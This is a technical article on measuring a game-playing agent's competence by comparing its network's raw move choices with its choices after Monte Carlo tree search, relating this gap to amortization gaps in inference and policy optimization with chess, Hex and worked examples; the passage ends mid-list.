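# Measuring an agent's competence by comparing its network's own choices with its choices after search

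## A network's own choices, its choices after search, and why compare them

DeepMind's program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its neural network can choose a move immediately from the current position, or the program can use the same network to guide a search through possible continuations, which usually finds a better move. Researchers measure the difference between these two choices to report playing strength or to study training. The difference might also let an observer estimate the agent's *competence*, which is how well it can pursue a goal, as distinct from which goal it pursues. Such an estimate would help anyone who tries to infer an agent's goal from its actions, because an odd action can come from an unexpected goal or from a mistake.

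*Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) gives a chess position in which a network's own choice differs from its choice after search. White can force checkmate in two moves: the queen goes to g8 with check, a black rook captures it, and a knight moves to f7 with mate. The network of Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source reproduction of AlphaZero for chess, put 60.69% of its probability on the knight move and 15.96% on the queen move. Its first choice was therefore the final move of the combination, played one move too early. When the program searched, it switched to the queen move after visiting 11 positions and found the mate after 15, in less than a millisecond.

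The two percentages come from the network's *raw policy*, the action probabilities it gives in one pass without search. Its second output, the *value estimate*, predicts how well things will go from a given position. Lc0's value estimate corresponded to a 36.2% chance of winning after the knight move and 79.4% after the queen move. The value estimates therefore favored the queen move, which was better, while the raw policy favored the knight move. A player that takes the most probable move doesn't benefit from these values, because they belong to positions one move later. To get them, the program has to apply the rules of chess and run the network again on each new position, which is already a very small search.

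Lc0 and AlphaZero use Monte Carlo tree search, which runs simulations to build a tree of continuations from the current position. Each simulation follows moves that have scored well so far or that the raw policy rates highly, with extra weight on moves that few simulations have tried. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program runs the network there and includes the value estimate in the average score of every move on the path. A move with a high prior probability therefore gets more simulations early on, but fewer later if the positions it leads to look poor. If a simulation reaches the end of the game, the program uses the actual result instead of the network's estimate, which is how Lc0's estimate for the queen move rose to 100%. When the simulations run out, the program plays the move with the most visits, as *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) explains.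 The resulting action choices are the *search-improved policy*, and the number of simulations allowed is the *search budget*.

Search improves the policy as long as its value estimates are accurate enough, according to *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023). In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2021) show search both correcting and worsening the network's choice in chess endgames with so few pieces that databases hold the correct result of every move. In one, Black can check with the queen on a1, which only draws, or on g1, which wins. Lc0's raw policy gave a slightly higher probability to the drawing check (0.1065) than to the winning one (0.0974). The value estimates were 0.0067 and 0.3477, on a scale where 0 is a draw and 1 a win, and the search switched to the winning check within a few simulations. In another endgame, the raw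 policy chose a winning pawn advance, but the value estimates were higher for a king move that only draws, and a search of 1,600 simulations chose the king move.

### How search and network train each other

The advantage of search over the raw policy drives the training of these programs. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, named their method *expert iteration* and tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges. The *apprentice* is a network that picks moves quickly, and the *expert* is a tree search that the apprentice guides. In each round, the apprentice plays against itself to produce positions, and the expert searches each one and records which moves it favours. A new apprentice then trains to predict the expert's choices and guides the search in the next round.

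The apprentice can be simpler than a deep network. *Biasing MCTS with Features for General Games* (Soemers, Piette and Browne, 2019) used a weighted sum of simple board patterns. The loop requires only that the apprentice answers in a fixed, short time and that the expert can spend more time improving the answer.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, independently developed the same loop for AlphaGo Zero, a Go program and the forerunner of AlphaZero. AlphaGo Zero started with random weights and played against itself. For each move, it ran 1,600 simulations and drew the move from the resulting search probabilities. Training then moved the network's raw policy closer to the search probabilities and its value estimate closer to the actual winner of the game. The updated network guided the searches in the following games. AlphaGo Zero played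 4.9 million games this way over about three days.

Anthony and his co-authors identify two factors that control how fast such a loop learns. The first is the performance gap between the apprentice and the improved expert. A new apprentice learns by imitating the expert, so it can't become stronger than the expert in that round. The second is how close the new apprentice comes to the expert.

The search budget directly affects the size of that performance gap. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, a report on training a small chess network on one eight-GPU machine, Braun (2026) notes that small searches may mostly repeat the network's initial preference, leaving little to imitate. Very deep searches give good examples but too few of them. In the report's training runs, Braun raised the budget in stages from 300 to 800 visits per move.

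Some apprentices come much closer to their expert's strength than others. In Hex, Anthony and colleagues trained a network to copy a plain tree search that ran 10,000 simulations per move without any network. Playing with no search at all, the trained network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied. The same paper describes an earlier attempt on Atari video games in which the network stayed well below its expert even with 800,000 examples. A network can also strengthen the search. When the Hex network guided the search, it won 97% of its games against the plain version, whereas doubling the plain version's simulations produced a win rate of only 56%. Most of the expert's added strength in that comparison came from what the apprentice had learned.

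Even in a very small game, a network's own choices can remain worse than its choices after search. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports that AlphaZero plays tic-tac-toe optimally with search, but considerably worse when it has to sample moves from its raw policy. Training never required the raw policy to be optimal, only good enough for the search to reach the right move.

Some training methods already use the difference between the two policies as a sign of what the network has yet to learn. Braun trains more often on positions where search substantially changed the network's move probabilities. Soemers and colleagues add new board patterns to their apprentice where its probabilities differ most from the expert's. Using the same difference as evidence about an agent's competence extends this practice.

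### Why an observer needs a measure of competence

Suppose an observer sees a player move its knight to f7 in the mate-in-two position and does not know what the player wants. From the move alone, the observer cannot tell whether the player was trying to win and overlooked the mate, or saw the mate but preferred a longer game or did not want to give up its queen.

Watching more games helps less than one would hope, because the observer can keep almost any theory about the goal by assuming a weaker player, and almost any theory about the player's skill by assuming a more unusual goal. There is a formal proof that behaviour alone underdetermines goals in this way. An estimate of competence that does not depend on the same guess about the goal would help. The knight move is strong evidence of an unusual goal if players of this kind almost never miss a mate in two, but weak evidence if they often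 do.

One way to get such an estimate is to grade the agent against something stronger. Chess has two candidates, which *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) contrasts. Tablebases, which are databases of solved endgames, give perfect moves but cover only positions with few pieces. Conventional chess engines can handle any position, but in most cases they offer no absolute guarantee that their moves are right. Most tasks outside board games have no equivalent of either. Grading is hardest for the strongest agent in a field, because nothing better is available to grade it. AlphaGo Zero was in this situation when Silver and colleagues tested it. Its Elo rating was 5,185, and the next program, AlphaGo Master, was rated 4,858. A 200-point lead on this scale means a 75% chance of winning. AlphaGo Master had itself beaten leading human professionals 60–0.

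The gap between raw and search-improved policy avoids this problem because the reference comes from the agent's own network. Silver and colleagues also entered AlphaGo Zero's raw network in the tournament, where it played the move it rated most probable. It scored 3,055, which is 2,130 points below the same network with five seconds of search per move. From this comparison, an observer could learn that the raw network misses a great deal, without needing a stronger outside player. But the observer would need access to the network and a way to simulate what follows from each action, not just a record of the agent's past moves.

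The comparison also works on a single decision. Lc0's switch to the queen move after searching 11 positions suggests that the knight move was an error by the standard of the network's own value estimates. Search favours moves that score well on whatever the value estimate predicts, which for Lc0 is winning at chess, so the switch is evidence of a mistake by the agent only if the agent is trying to win.

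A reference produced by searching with the agent's own network also has that network's weaknesses. Zhou and Riis describe another position, from a game between Lc0 and the chess engine Stockfish, in which White has a forced mate in five. The raw policy gave 35.9% to a different move and 16.5% to the correct one, and the value estimates for the two moves were nearly equal. Lc0 had still not found the mate after exploring more than a million positions, so an observer who relied on its search would have seen no sign of a mistake. A traditional engine would typically find such a mate almost at once.

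### Competence alone and competence with more computation

So far, "competence" has covered both how good the network is when it acts alone and how good it can become with more computation. Braun's chess results show how much the two can differ. Every row of the table uses the same weights, and only the number of searches per move changes.

| Searches per move | Rating | Gain over the row above |
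|---|---|---|
| None (raw policy) | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Braun calculated these ratings, which Braun calls "benchmark Elo", from 100-game matches against Stockfish 13 at fixed search limits, using a published calibration of those limits to convert scores into ratings. They are not comparable to AlphaGo Zero's ratings or to human ratings. They are also somewhat uncertain, since the raw policy was rated 1,658 against one Stockfish setting and 1,717 against a stronger one. Differences of several hundred points are much larger than that uncertainty.

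The network alone, in a single pass, has a rating of about 1,658. Measuring how good it can become means rating a larger system, made up of the network, the search procedure, an exact simulator of the rules and a search budget. That system has a different rating at each budget, and nothing in the table suggests that the rating stops rising at 100,000 searches. The gains do get smaller, even though from 100 searches onwards each row has ten times the budget of the one before it.

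Confusing the two agents leads to errors in both directions. An observer who watches the raw network play but credits it with the competence of the version rated 3,251 will think many of its ordinary blunders are deliberate and look for a goal that explains them. An observer who watches the program play with 1,000 searches per move but judges it by its raw policy will expect far more mistakes than it makes, and may mistake a move that served another goal for a blunder. The relevant comparison for the program with 1,000 searches is the same program with a larger search budget. Going from 1,000 searches to 100,000 adds 326 points, much less than the 1,593 that separate the raw policy from the top of the table.

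The size of the gap alone is not enough to tell how good a network is without search. *Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues, 2019) compared Hex networks from three stages of one training run with the same networks guiding 800 search iterations per move. Search added 481 Elo points early in training, 244 about halfway through and 171 at the end. Each tournament had its own Elo scale, so the three figures are only roughly comparable, but the gap shrank by a large amount as the raw network got stronger.

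A small gap between a network's own choices and its choices after search could also mean that the network is very poor. Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim, a game of taking counters from heaps that has a simple mathematical solution. On larger boards, the raw policy frequently gave the search no useful guidance, and the value estimates were no better than random guesses. A search that depends on such a network can do little to correct its errors until it can reach the end of the game, so the policy after search should be about as weak as the raw policy.

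## Defining the gap

A small difference between a network's own choices and its choices after search can mean that the network is strong or that the search is weak. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how far the network's own choices fall short of the best possible ones and how much of that shortfall the search removes. Research on *amortization* developed around a different problem, but it provides most of what is needed to define these two quantities.

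To amortize a cost is to spread it out. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) uses the word for methods that train a model to predict the solutions of many similar optimization problems. Training is slow but happens once, and each answer then takes a single pass through the model. In one example, a trained network answered a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds.

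Amos calls a model *fully amortized* if it predicts the solution without using the objective, and *semi-amortized* if it uses the objective while predicting, usually to improve its answer in steps. A policy network that picks an action in one pass is fully amortized. The same network with search is closer to semi-amortized, because the search starts from the network's output and then tests it. A one-pass answer can be worse than the best answer for that particular case, and the *amortization gap* is the difference between them.

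### The gap in statistical inference

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018) separated the amortization gap from a loss unrelated to amortization in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*. A variational autoencoder is a model that generates data, such as images, from a set of hidden variables. Inference works backward from an image to the values of the hidden variables that probably produced it. The exact answer is a probability distribution that is impractical to compute, so researchers pick a simple family of distributions, such as independent bell curves, and look for the member that best fits it.

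A variational autoencoder uses an *encoder*, a network that predicts a suitable member of the family for any image in one pass, instead of running that optimization separately for each image. The encoder uses the same parameters for every image, and *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) describes amortization as this sharing of parameters across all observations.

The score for an approximation is a quantity L, which is a lower bound on log p(x), the log-probability that the model assigns to image x. If the approximation is exact, L equals log p(x), and otherwise it is lower. Let L(network) be the score of the encoder's prediction and L(best) the score of the best member of the family for that image. The definitions are then:

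- inference gap = log p(x) − L(network)
- approximation gap = log p(x) − L(best)
- amortization gap = L(best) − L(network)

The inference gap is the sum of the approximation gap and the amortization gap. The approximation gap is the loss from using a family that is too simple, and extra computation on the image would not remove it. The amortization gap is the loss from predicting the answer instead of optimizing it for that image. Neither can be negative, since L never exceeds log p(x) and no member of the family scores higher than the best one. For variational autoencoders, the inference gap also equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch, between the encoder's approximation and the exact distribution. The approximation gap is the same divergence for the best member of the family.

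To estimate L(best), Cremer and colleagues ran an optimizer on each image until the score stopped improving. For log p(x), they used the higher of two lower bounds from sampling methods. They checked the sampling estimate on simulated data and found that its error was within 0.1 nats for the two simpler datasets and within 1 nat for the hardest. (A nat is the unit of log-probability with natural logarithms, so a difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.) The amortization gap does not include log p(x), so it does not depend on this estimate.

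The table gives their results, in nats, for models with independent bell curves. The images are handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and color photographs reduced to three bits per pixel (3-bit CIFAR). The last column is the amortization gap divided by the inference gap.

| Dataset | Approximation gap | Amortization gap | Inference gap | Amortization share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
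| MNIST | 1.43 | 1.34 | 2.77 | 48% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.06 | 4.22 | 7.28 | 58% |
| 3-bit CIFAR | 14.75 | 37.47 | 52.22 | 72% |

The two losses were about equal on the digits, but the encoder's imperfect predictions caused most of the loss on the photographs. This is partly because the encoder trains together with the rest of the model, which learns to produce exact distributions that the simple family can fit, and this keeps the approximation gap small.

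When Cremer and colleagues enlarged the encoder from 200 to 500 units per hidden layer, the amortization gap fell from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on MNIST and from 4.22 to 3.09 on Fashion-MNIST. The approximation gap did not fall on either dataset. In another test, they kept a trained model's decoder fixed and gave it a deliberately weak encoder with no hidden layers. The amortization gap was 43.22 nats with independent bell curves and about 13 with either of two more flexible families of distributions. The parameters that made these families more flexible also gave the encoder more capacity, so a change meant to reduce the approximation gap mostly reduced the amortization gap.

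These measurements come from images that the models had trained on. On new images, the encoder did worse, and Cremer and colleagues found that it overfitted more than the generating part of the model did. Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018), in *Amortized Inference Regularization*, showed that restricting the encoder can reduce this overfitting. Adding noise to the encoder's input during training cut the inference gap on unseen MNIST images from 8.54 to 6.34 nats, but slightly increased it on OMNIGLOT, a dataset of handwritten characters. The amortization gap therefore depends on both the network and the cases used to measure it, so an observer who measures it on familiar cases may underestimate it on unfamiliar ones.

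Authors also disagree slightly on which network the gap describes. Cremer and colleagues measure it for the network that training produced. Shu and colleagues define it for the best network that a given architecture allows, which leaves out any failure of training. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) shows how much the architecture alone can matter for networks that infer an unknown function from n example points. In a simple case, the main part of the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n if the encoder averages its inputs, and in proportion to 1/n² if the encoder also receives averages of their products. The trained network is the relevant one for judging a particular agent, but an observer cannot tell from its gap whether more training would close it.

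### From inference to action

The same reasoning applies to a network that chooses actions. In *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020) studied simulated robots that learn to move by collecting rewards. The policy network reads the robot's current state and outputs the center and spread of a bell curve over motor commands. The robot draws its action from that curve. One could instead find the best curve for each state by optimization, so the network's output is an amortized answer.

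The objective J has two parts. One is the expected value of the action according to *value networks*, which predict future reward for a given state and action. The other is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. In the experiments, the reference gave every action equal probability, so the penalty favored keeping some randomness. For any state:

J(policy network) ≤ J(best policy in the class)

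The difference between the two sides is the amortization gap. "In the class" means the comparison is with the best bell curve for that state. The gap excludes anything that no bell curve could express, just as the amortization gap in inference excludes the approximation gap.

Marino and colleagues estimated the gap from 100 states that the agent encountered while acting. In each state, they started from the network's output and ran 100 steps of gradient ascent, adjusting the center and spread of the curve to raise J. They used the average increase in J as their estimate and repeated the procedure for five training runs with different random seeds. They started from the network's output because learned values are usually accurate near the agent's current policy. However, gradient ascent from there can miss a better region of actions farther away, and their plots show several separate peaks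 in J for some states.

A network that receives the gradient of J and revises its answer five times had a smaller average gap than an ordinary one-pass policy in every environment. For both kinds of network, the gap was small relative to J and made almost no difference when the finished agent acted. Adding 50 gradient steps per decision to the one-pass agents did not noticeably change their reward. Giving the revising agents five more revisions reduced their estimated gap further, but their reward generally did not rise, and it fell slightly on two robots, HalfCheetah and Walker2d.

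Reducing the gap during training was more useful than reducing it afterward. When Marino and colleagues trained agents with one, two or five revisions per decision, more revisions generally led to higher reward and a smaller gap. An agent that optimizes its actions well during training spends more time in states that its value networks rate highly. The rewards it receives there become training data, which can correct ratings that were too high. Extra optimization after training can't correct them, because the value networks no longer change.

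Marino and colleagues give two warnings about their estimates. First, the score comes from learned value networks, which may be biased. They compared the predictions with what actually happened after 100 state–action pairs and found that, under the default settings, the revising agent overestimated its values more than the one-pass agent did. To keep the bias down, they had to train the revising agent with a stronger penalty on uncertain values. Second, gaps are hard to compare between agents because each agent has its own value networks and therefore its own objective, so a gap of 2 may not represent the same loss for two different robots.

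A small gap on this score means that a robot's policy nearly maximizes its own value estimate, but the robot may still walk badly if that estimate is wrong.

### Splitting the shortfall

True value avoids both problems, because it is the actual expected outcome and is the same for every agent. Let V(raw) be the true value, from a given state, of play by the raw policy. Let V(search) be the same for the search-improved policy at a stated budget, and V(perfect) the highest value that any policy could achieve from there under the same conditions. The shortfall of the raw policy is V(perfect) − V(raw), and it splits into two parts:

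V(perfect) − V(raw) = [V(perfect) − V(search)] + [V(search) − V(raw)]

The equation holds however good or bad the search is, because V(search) cancels. V(perfect) − V(search) is the loss that remains after search, and it cannot be negative, since no policy does better than perfect play. The measured gap, V(search) − V(raw), is therefore a lower bound on the raw policy's shortfall from perfect play.

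The measured gap is the only part of the raw policy's shortfall from perfect play that an observer can obtain without an *oracle*, a source of perfect answers. To estimate it, the observer plays many games from the same state with each version of the agent and averages the results. Suppose that a win is worth 1 point, and that the raw policy scores 0.40 points per game and the search-improved policy 0.70. The measured gap is 0.30. Since no policy can score more than 1, the shortfall is between 0.30 and 0.60. With a limited number of games, luck can push the estimated gap above the true shortfall, so the bound applies to averages over unlimited play.

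The opponent also matters. Against an opponent who makes mistakes, a player who sets traps can score more than one who follows a table of theoretically correct moves. So "perfect" in the equation has to mean the best possible play against that particular opponent, unless the opponent is perfect too.

An observer can also apply the equation to a single move by assuming perfect play afterwards. Even the measured gap then requires an oracle, since only a solved game gives the true value of each move. The first two rows use the two solved chess endgames from Haque, Wei and Müller. Search replaced a drawing move with a winning one in the queen endgame and did the reverse in the pawn endgame. The third row is an invented case in which the raw policy and search both choose a drawing move although a win is available. A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0, and the raw policy plays its most probable move.

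| Position | Perfect | After search | Raw | Shortfall | Measured gap | Loss after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen check | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pawn advance | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Invented case | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the queen endgame, the measured gap equals the shortfall. In the pawn endgame, the gap is negative because the search made the choice worse. The invented case should worry an observer most, since its gap is zero even though the error is the largest possible on this scale.

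In this single-move version, if true value is the score, the measured gap is at most equal to the amortization gap in the strict sense. A robot's policy network can output only bell curves, but a chess network can put any probabilities on the legal moves. The best policy in the chess network's class for a given position therefore plays a best move with certainty, so the strict gap for that decision is the network's whole shortfall from a best move.

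### The agent's own value estimate as the yardstick

Playing out whole games is slow, and in many tasks it is impossible. The obvious substitute is to score both choices with the agent's own value estimate. The gap is then easy to compute, but it is no longer a lower bound on the shortfall.

To see why, let the *error* for an action be its estimated value minus its true value. Then:

gap in estimated value = gap in true value + error(search's action) − error(raw policy's action)

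If the network overestimates the action that the search picks, the gap in estimated value can exceed the shortfall. These errors do not tend to cancel out, because the search picks actions partly for their high estimates, and an action can have a high estimate simply because the network overrates it. In the pawn endgame, the raw policy's move was already winning, so the shortfall was zero, but the network's value estimates were higher for the drawing king move. An observer using those estimates would have recorded a positive gap and concluded that the raw policy had made a mistake.

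Amos gives the same warning for control problems. A value network can have large errors on unusual inputs, so directly optimizing its output may produce a policy that has a very high estimated value but performs poorly on the real system. There may be a mild example of this on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, where extra revisions lowered the estimated gap but also slightly lowered the reward.

If no estimate is wrong by more than Λ, the two errors can make the gap in estimated value exceed the shortfall by at most 2Λ. If the search's action leads by more than 2Λ in estimated value, its true value is also higher. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) uses the same factor of two in its analysis of learning: a disturbance of size Λ in the scores can change the top-ranked action only in states where the two best actions are at most 2Λ apart. Value errors therefore matter most in close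 decisions. However, an observer usually can't find Λ without access to true values, which the agent's own estimate was supposed to make unnecessary.

A weaker bound still holds, since the gap in estimated value cannot exceed the difference between the highest estimate and the estimate for the raw policy's action. But that difference measures how much two outputs of the same agent disagree, and both can be wrong even when they agree perfectly.

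### What changes when the reference is a search

In inference, optimizing each case separately gives something close to the best answer for that case. *Brain-like Variational Inference* (2024) notes that this can greatly reduce the amortization gap but takes more computation per case, and the optimizer has a natural stopping point when the score no longer improves. The term "amortization gap" fits the difference between raw and search-improved play less well, because a game search usually stops when its budget runs out, not when it has found the best answer. Braun's ratings kept rising with the budget, so each budget gives a different reference and a different gap, and a measured gap means little unless the budget is reported with it.

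The gap between the network's own choice and its choice after search can also be negative, because search can make the choice worse, as it did in the pawn endgame. The amortization gap in inference is never negative, because L(best) is by definition the highest score in the family. A positive average over many positions may hide cases in which search made the choice worse. In the two real endgames, the gaps of 1 and −1 add up to zero, although search changed the result of both.

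Search can also use information that the network does not contain. A chess search applies the rules of the game, which is how Lc0 could confirm the mate in two. However, Cremer and colleagues used only the image and the trained model when they optimized the answer for an image, and Marino and colleagues used only the agent's learned value networks for their gradient steps.

Suppose that a tic-tac-toe network has random weights, but its search examines every continuation to the end of the game. The search-improved policy is then perfect, so the measured gap equals the raw policy's whole shortfall from perfect play. The bound is still correct, because the raw policy is that bad. But all the skill comes from the rules and the computation, so the large gap is no evidence that the network has any ability that it fails to use in a single pass.

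### The recovered share

The lower bound leaves open how close the measured gap comes to the shortfall. The *recovered share* expresses this as a fraction:

recovered share = measured gap / shortfall = [V(search) − V(raw)] / [V(perfect) − V(raw)]

A share of 1 means the search corrects everything the raw policy gets wrong, and 0 means it gives no net improvement. The share is negative if search makes play worse. It is undefined where the raw policy is already perfect, because the shortfall is zero. Since many positions are like this, it is safer to total the gaps and the shortfalls over a whole set of positions before dividing. For the two real endgames, the total gap is 0 and the total shortfall is 1, so the recovered share is 0. The earlier example, with scores of 0.40 and 0.70, has a recovered share of at least 50%, because the shortfall is at most 0.60.

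The last column of the inference table is closely related to this number. It gives the share of the total loss that disappears when an optimizer replaces the encoder's prediction with the best member of the same family. On 3-bit CIFAR, that share was 72% for the model with independent bell curves. Cremer and colleagues also trained a model with a more flexible family, and its amortization gap was 42.12 of 43.72 nats, or 96%. The two models had fairly similar amortization gaps, but the reference came much closer to the exact answer in the flexible model. The recovered share likewise depends on the reference as well as the network, so it can change with the search budget while the network stays the same.

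Rearranging the definition gives measured gap = recovered share × shortfall. A gap can therefore be small because the shortfall is small, as with the Hex network late in training, or because the recovered share is low, as is likely on large Nim boards. For example, a gap of 0.10 could come from a shortfall of 0.10 if the search recovers all of it, or from a shortfall of 0.50 if the search recovers a fifth. Estimating the shortfall from a measured gap therefore requires either knowing the recovered share, which can be measured directly only on solved tasks, or using the share from a similar task.

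## Computing the search-improved policy

Two searches with the same network and budget can try different moves, or make different choices from the same results, so the measured gap depends on the search algorithm. The usual reference is AlphaZero's algorithm, which Silver and colleagues described in full for AlphaGo Zero.

### One simulation, step by step

For every move *a* from a position *s*, the search tree stores the raw policy's probability P(s, a), called the *prior*, and the number of visits so far, N(s, a). It also stores the average value of the positions those visits reached, Q(s, a). Both N and Q start at 0.

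Each simulation starts at the current position and selects, at every position already in the tree, the move with the highest Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where

U(s, a) = c × P(s, a) × √(total visits to all moves from s) / (1 + N(s, a))

The constant c sets how strongly the search explores. The square root grows whenever a simulation passes through the position, but the denominator grows only when a simulation selects this move. While a move goes unselected, its U therefore rises slowly, and it rises faster if the move's prior is high. U shrinks as a move is selected repeatedly, but Q has no such decay, so Q decides the selection in the long run.

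When the simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the program *expands* the tree by adding that position and running the network on it once, which gives priors for the next moves and a value estimate v. The program then *backs up* v along the path, adding 1 to each move's visit count and recomputing the move's Q as the average of all values backed up through it. In a two-player game, v changes sign from one level to the next because a good position for one player is bad for the other.

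After the last simulation, the program converts the visit counts at the current position into probabilities:

π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / sum of N(b)^(1/τ) over all moves b

The *temperature* τ controls how strongly the choice favors the most visited move. At τ = 1, each move's probability equals its share of the visits. As τ approaches 0, the probability of playing the most visited move approaches 1. Choosing by visit counts is safer than choosing by Q alone, because a single lucky evaluation can give a move the highest average.

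### Three moves by hand

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The network's value estimates for the positions they lead to are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.0 for the player to move. To keep the arithmetic short, let c = 1 and let every visit to a move return that move's value estimate. Before the first simulation, the total number of visits is 0, so U is 0 for every move and the formula cannot distinguish between them. The table therefore adds 1 to the total under the square root.

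| Simulation | Q + U for A | Q + U for B | Q + U for C | Move tried | Visits to A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.14 | A | 2, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.17 | B | 2, 1, 0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | B | 2, 2, 0 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.22 | B | 2, 3, 0 |
| 6 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.24 | A | 3, 3, 0 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.26 | B | 3, 4, 0 |
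| 8 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.28 | B | 3, 5, 0 |

In the second simulation, A has one visit and Q = 0.1, so its score is 0.1 + 0.6 × √2 / 2 = 0.52. B has no visits, so its score is 0.3 × √2 = 0.42. The search visits A in the first two simulations because of A's higher prior, visits B in the third, and then gives B most of the remaining visits.

After three simulations, the most visited move is still A, the raw policy's first choice, so an observer would record no change. After five, the most visited move is B, and after 800 the visit counts would be about 740 for B, 54 for A and 6 for C.

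The search first visits C in simulation 24. Until then it has no information about C except its low prior, so the table would look the same even if C won the game immediately. An observer who used a budget of 16 would get the same result whether or not C was a winning move.

### Search as a compromise between prior and value

A formula can give a similar result without counting visits. It multiplies each prior by an exponential of the value estimate and rescales the products so that they add up to 1:

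new probability ∝ prior × exp(value / η)

With η = 0.1, the three products are 0.6 × e¹ = 1.63, 0.3 × e⁴ = 16.38 and 0.1 × e⁰ = 0.10. Dividing each by their sum, 18.11, gives about 0.09 for A, 0.90 for B and 0.01 for C. A smaller η gives the values more weight relative to the prior. At η = 1, A would still lead with 0.55 to 0.37 for B, and B overtakes A once η falls below about 0.43.

This formula gives the exact probabilities that maximize the expected value minus η times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior. The second term penalizes moving away from the raw policy, so researchers call the problem *regularized policy optimization*.

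Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that AlphaZero's search approximately solves a problem of this kind, although its designers had built the selection rule by hand without that aim. Each simulation adds one visit to one move. The paper proves that the move with the highest Q + U is the one whose extra visit raises the regularized objective fastest, so the visit shares keep moving toward the optimum. The strength of the penalty is

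λ = c × √N / (number of moves + N)

where N is the number of simulations so far. It shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so a larger budget makes the result depend more on the search's values and less on the prior. In the three-move example λ is 0.26 after 8 simulations and 0.035 after 800.

AlphaZero's rule matches the exponential formula only approximately, because it corresponds to the Kullback–Leibler divergence taken in the opposite direction. The solution is then λ × prior / (α − value), with α chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. With λ = 0.1, this gives 0.18, 0.80 and 0.02, a milder shift toward B than the exponential formula's 0.09, 0.90 and 0.01. After the eight simulations in the table, the exact solution would be 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. The visit shares are 0.36, 0.55 and 0.09, counting one extra visit for each move, as the paper does to avoid dividing by zero.

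Grill and colleagues give several reasons why the approximation is worst at small budgets. With eight simulations, each move's share of the visits can only be a multiple of one eighth. If the search finds a very good continuation late, Q changes at once, but the visit counts need many more simulations to reflect it. A move that is never visited cannot gain from the search.

"Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization" reports tests of a modified MuZero that uses the exact solution to the regularized optimization problem in place of visit counts. MuZero is a successor of AlphaZero that learns a model of its environment instead of receiving the rules. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions, the modified program did much better than the standard one at 5 simulations per step, but the two were close from about 24 simulations upward. At 5 simulations, most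 of the benefit came from using the exact solution as the training target. At 50, most of it came from using the solution to choose moves inside the tree. Two searches that differ greatly at a small simulation budget can therefore perform almost the same at a large one, which is a reason to distrust a gap measured only at a small budget.

### When search improves a policy

*Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition, under which a procedure improves a policy if the new policy's true value is at least as high in every state and higher in at least one. It distinguishes this from *greedification*, a weaker property that requires only that the new policy have a higher average value under the procedure's own estimates. Greedification guarantees improvement if those estimates are the true values of each action under the old policy, but not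 otherwise.

The exponential formula always has the weaker property, as long as the prior gives every move some probability. In the three-move example, the average estimate rises from 0.18 under the raw policy to 0.37. But if the network overrates B and B's true value is −0.2, the true average falls from 0 to −0.17, while the estimated average still rises by 0.19.

The values therefore have to be accurate enough to rank the moves correctly. If one move's estimated value exceeds another's by more than twice the largest possible error, it is the better move, as with the earlier bound of 2Λ. B leads A by 0.3, so switching to B is correct as long as both errors stay below 0.15.

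Searching deeper helps if the values at the edge of the tree are good. Oren and colleagues prove that solving the tree exactly, with the raw policy's true values at its edge, does at least as well as making the best change to a single move and then following the raw policy. Real searches don't solve the tree exactly or use true values, so the result describes an ideal that they approximate.

Even with exact action values, search can do worse than the raw policy if it never examines the best action. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example. Three actions have true values 0, 0 and 1, and the raw policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An agent that samples from this policy scores 0.2 on average. An agent that uses two simulations to find the exact values of the two most probable actions, then takes the better one, scores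 0 because it never examines the third.

### Planning with few simulations

Danihelka and colleagues redesigned the search so that it improves the policy at any budget, provided the values are correct. Their method adds an independent random number g(a), drawn from the Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each action's probability. The action with the highest total is a random sample from the policy, and the actions with the n highest totals are n different actions sampled without replacement.

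With a budget of n simulations, the simplest version of the method works as follows:

1. Draw one Gumbel number for each action and keep the n actions with the highest g(a) + log P(a).
2. Evaluate each of these actions once to get its value q(a).
3. Play the one with the highest g(a) + log P(a) + σ(q(a)), where σ is any increasing function.

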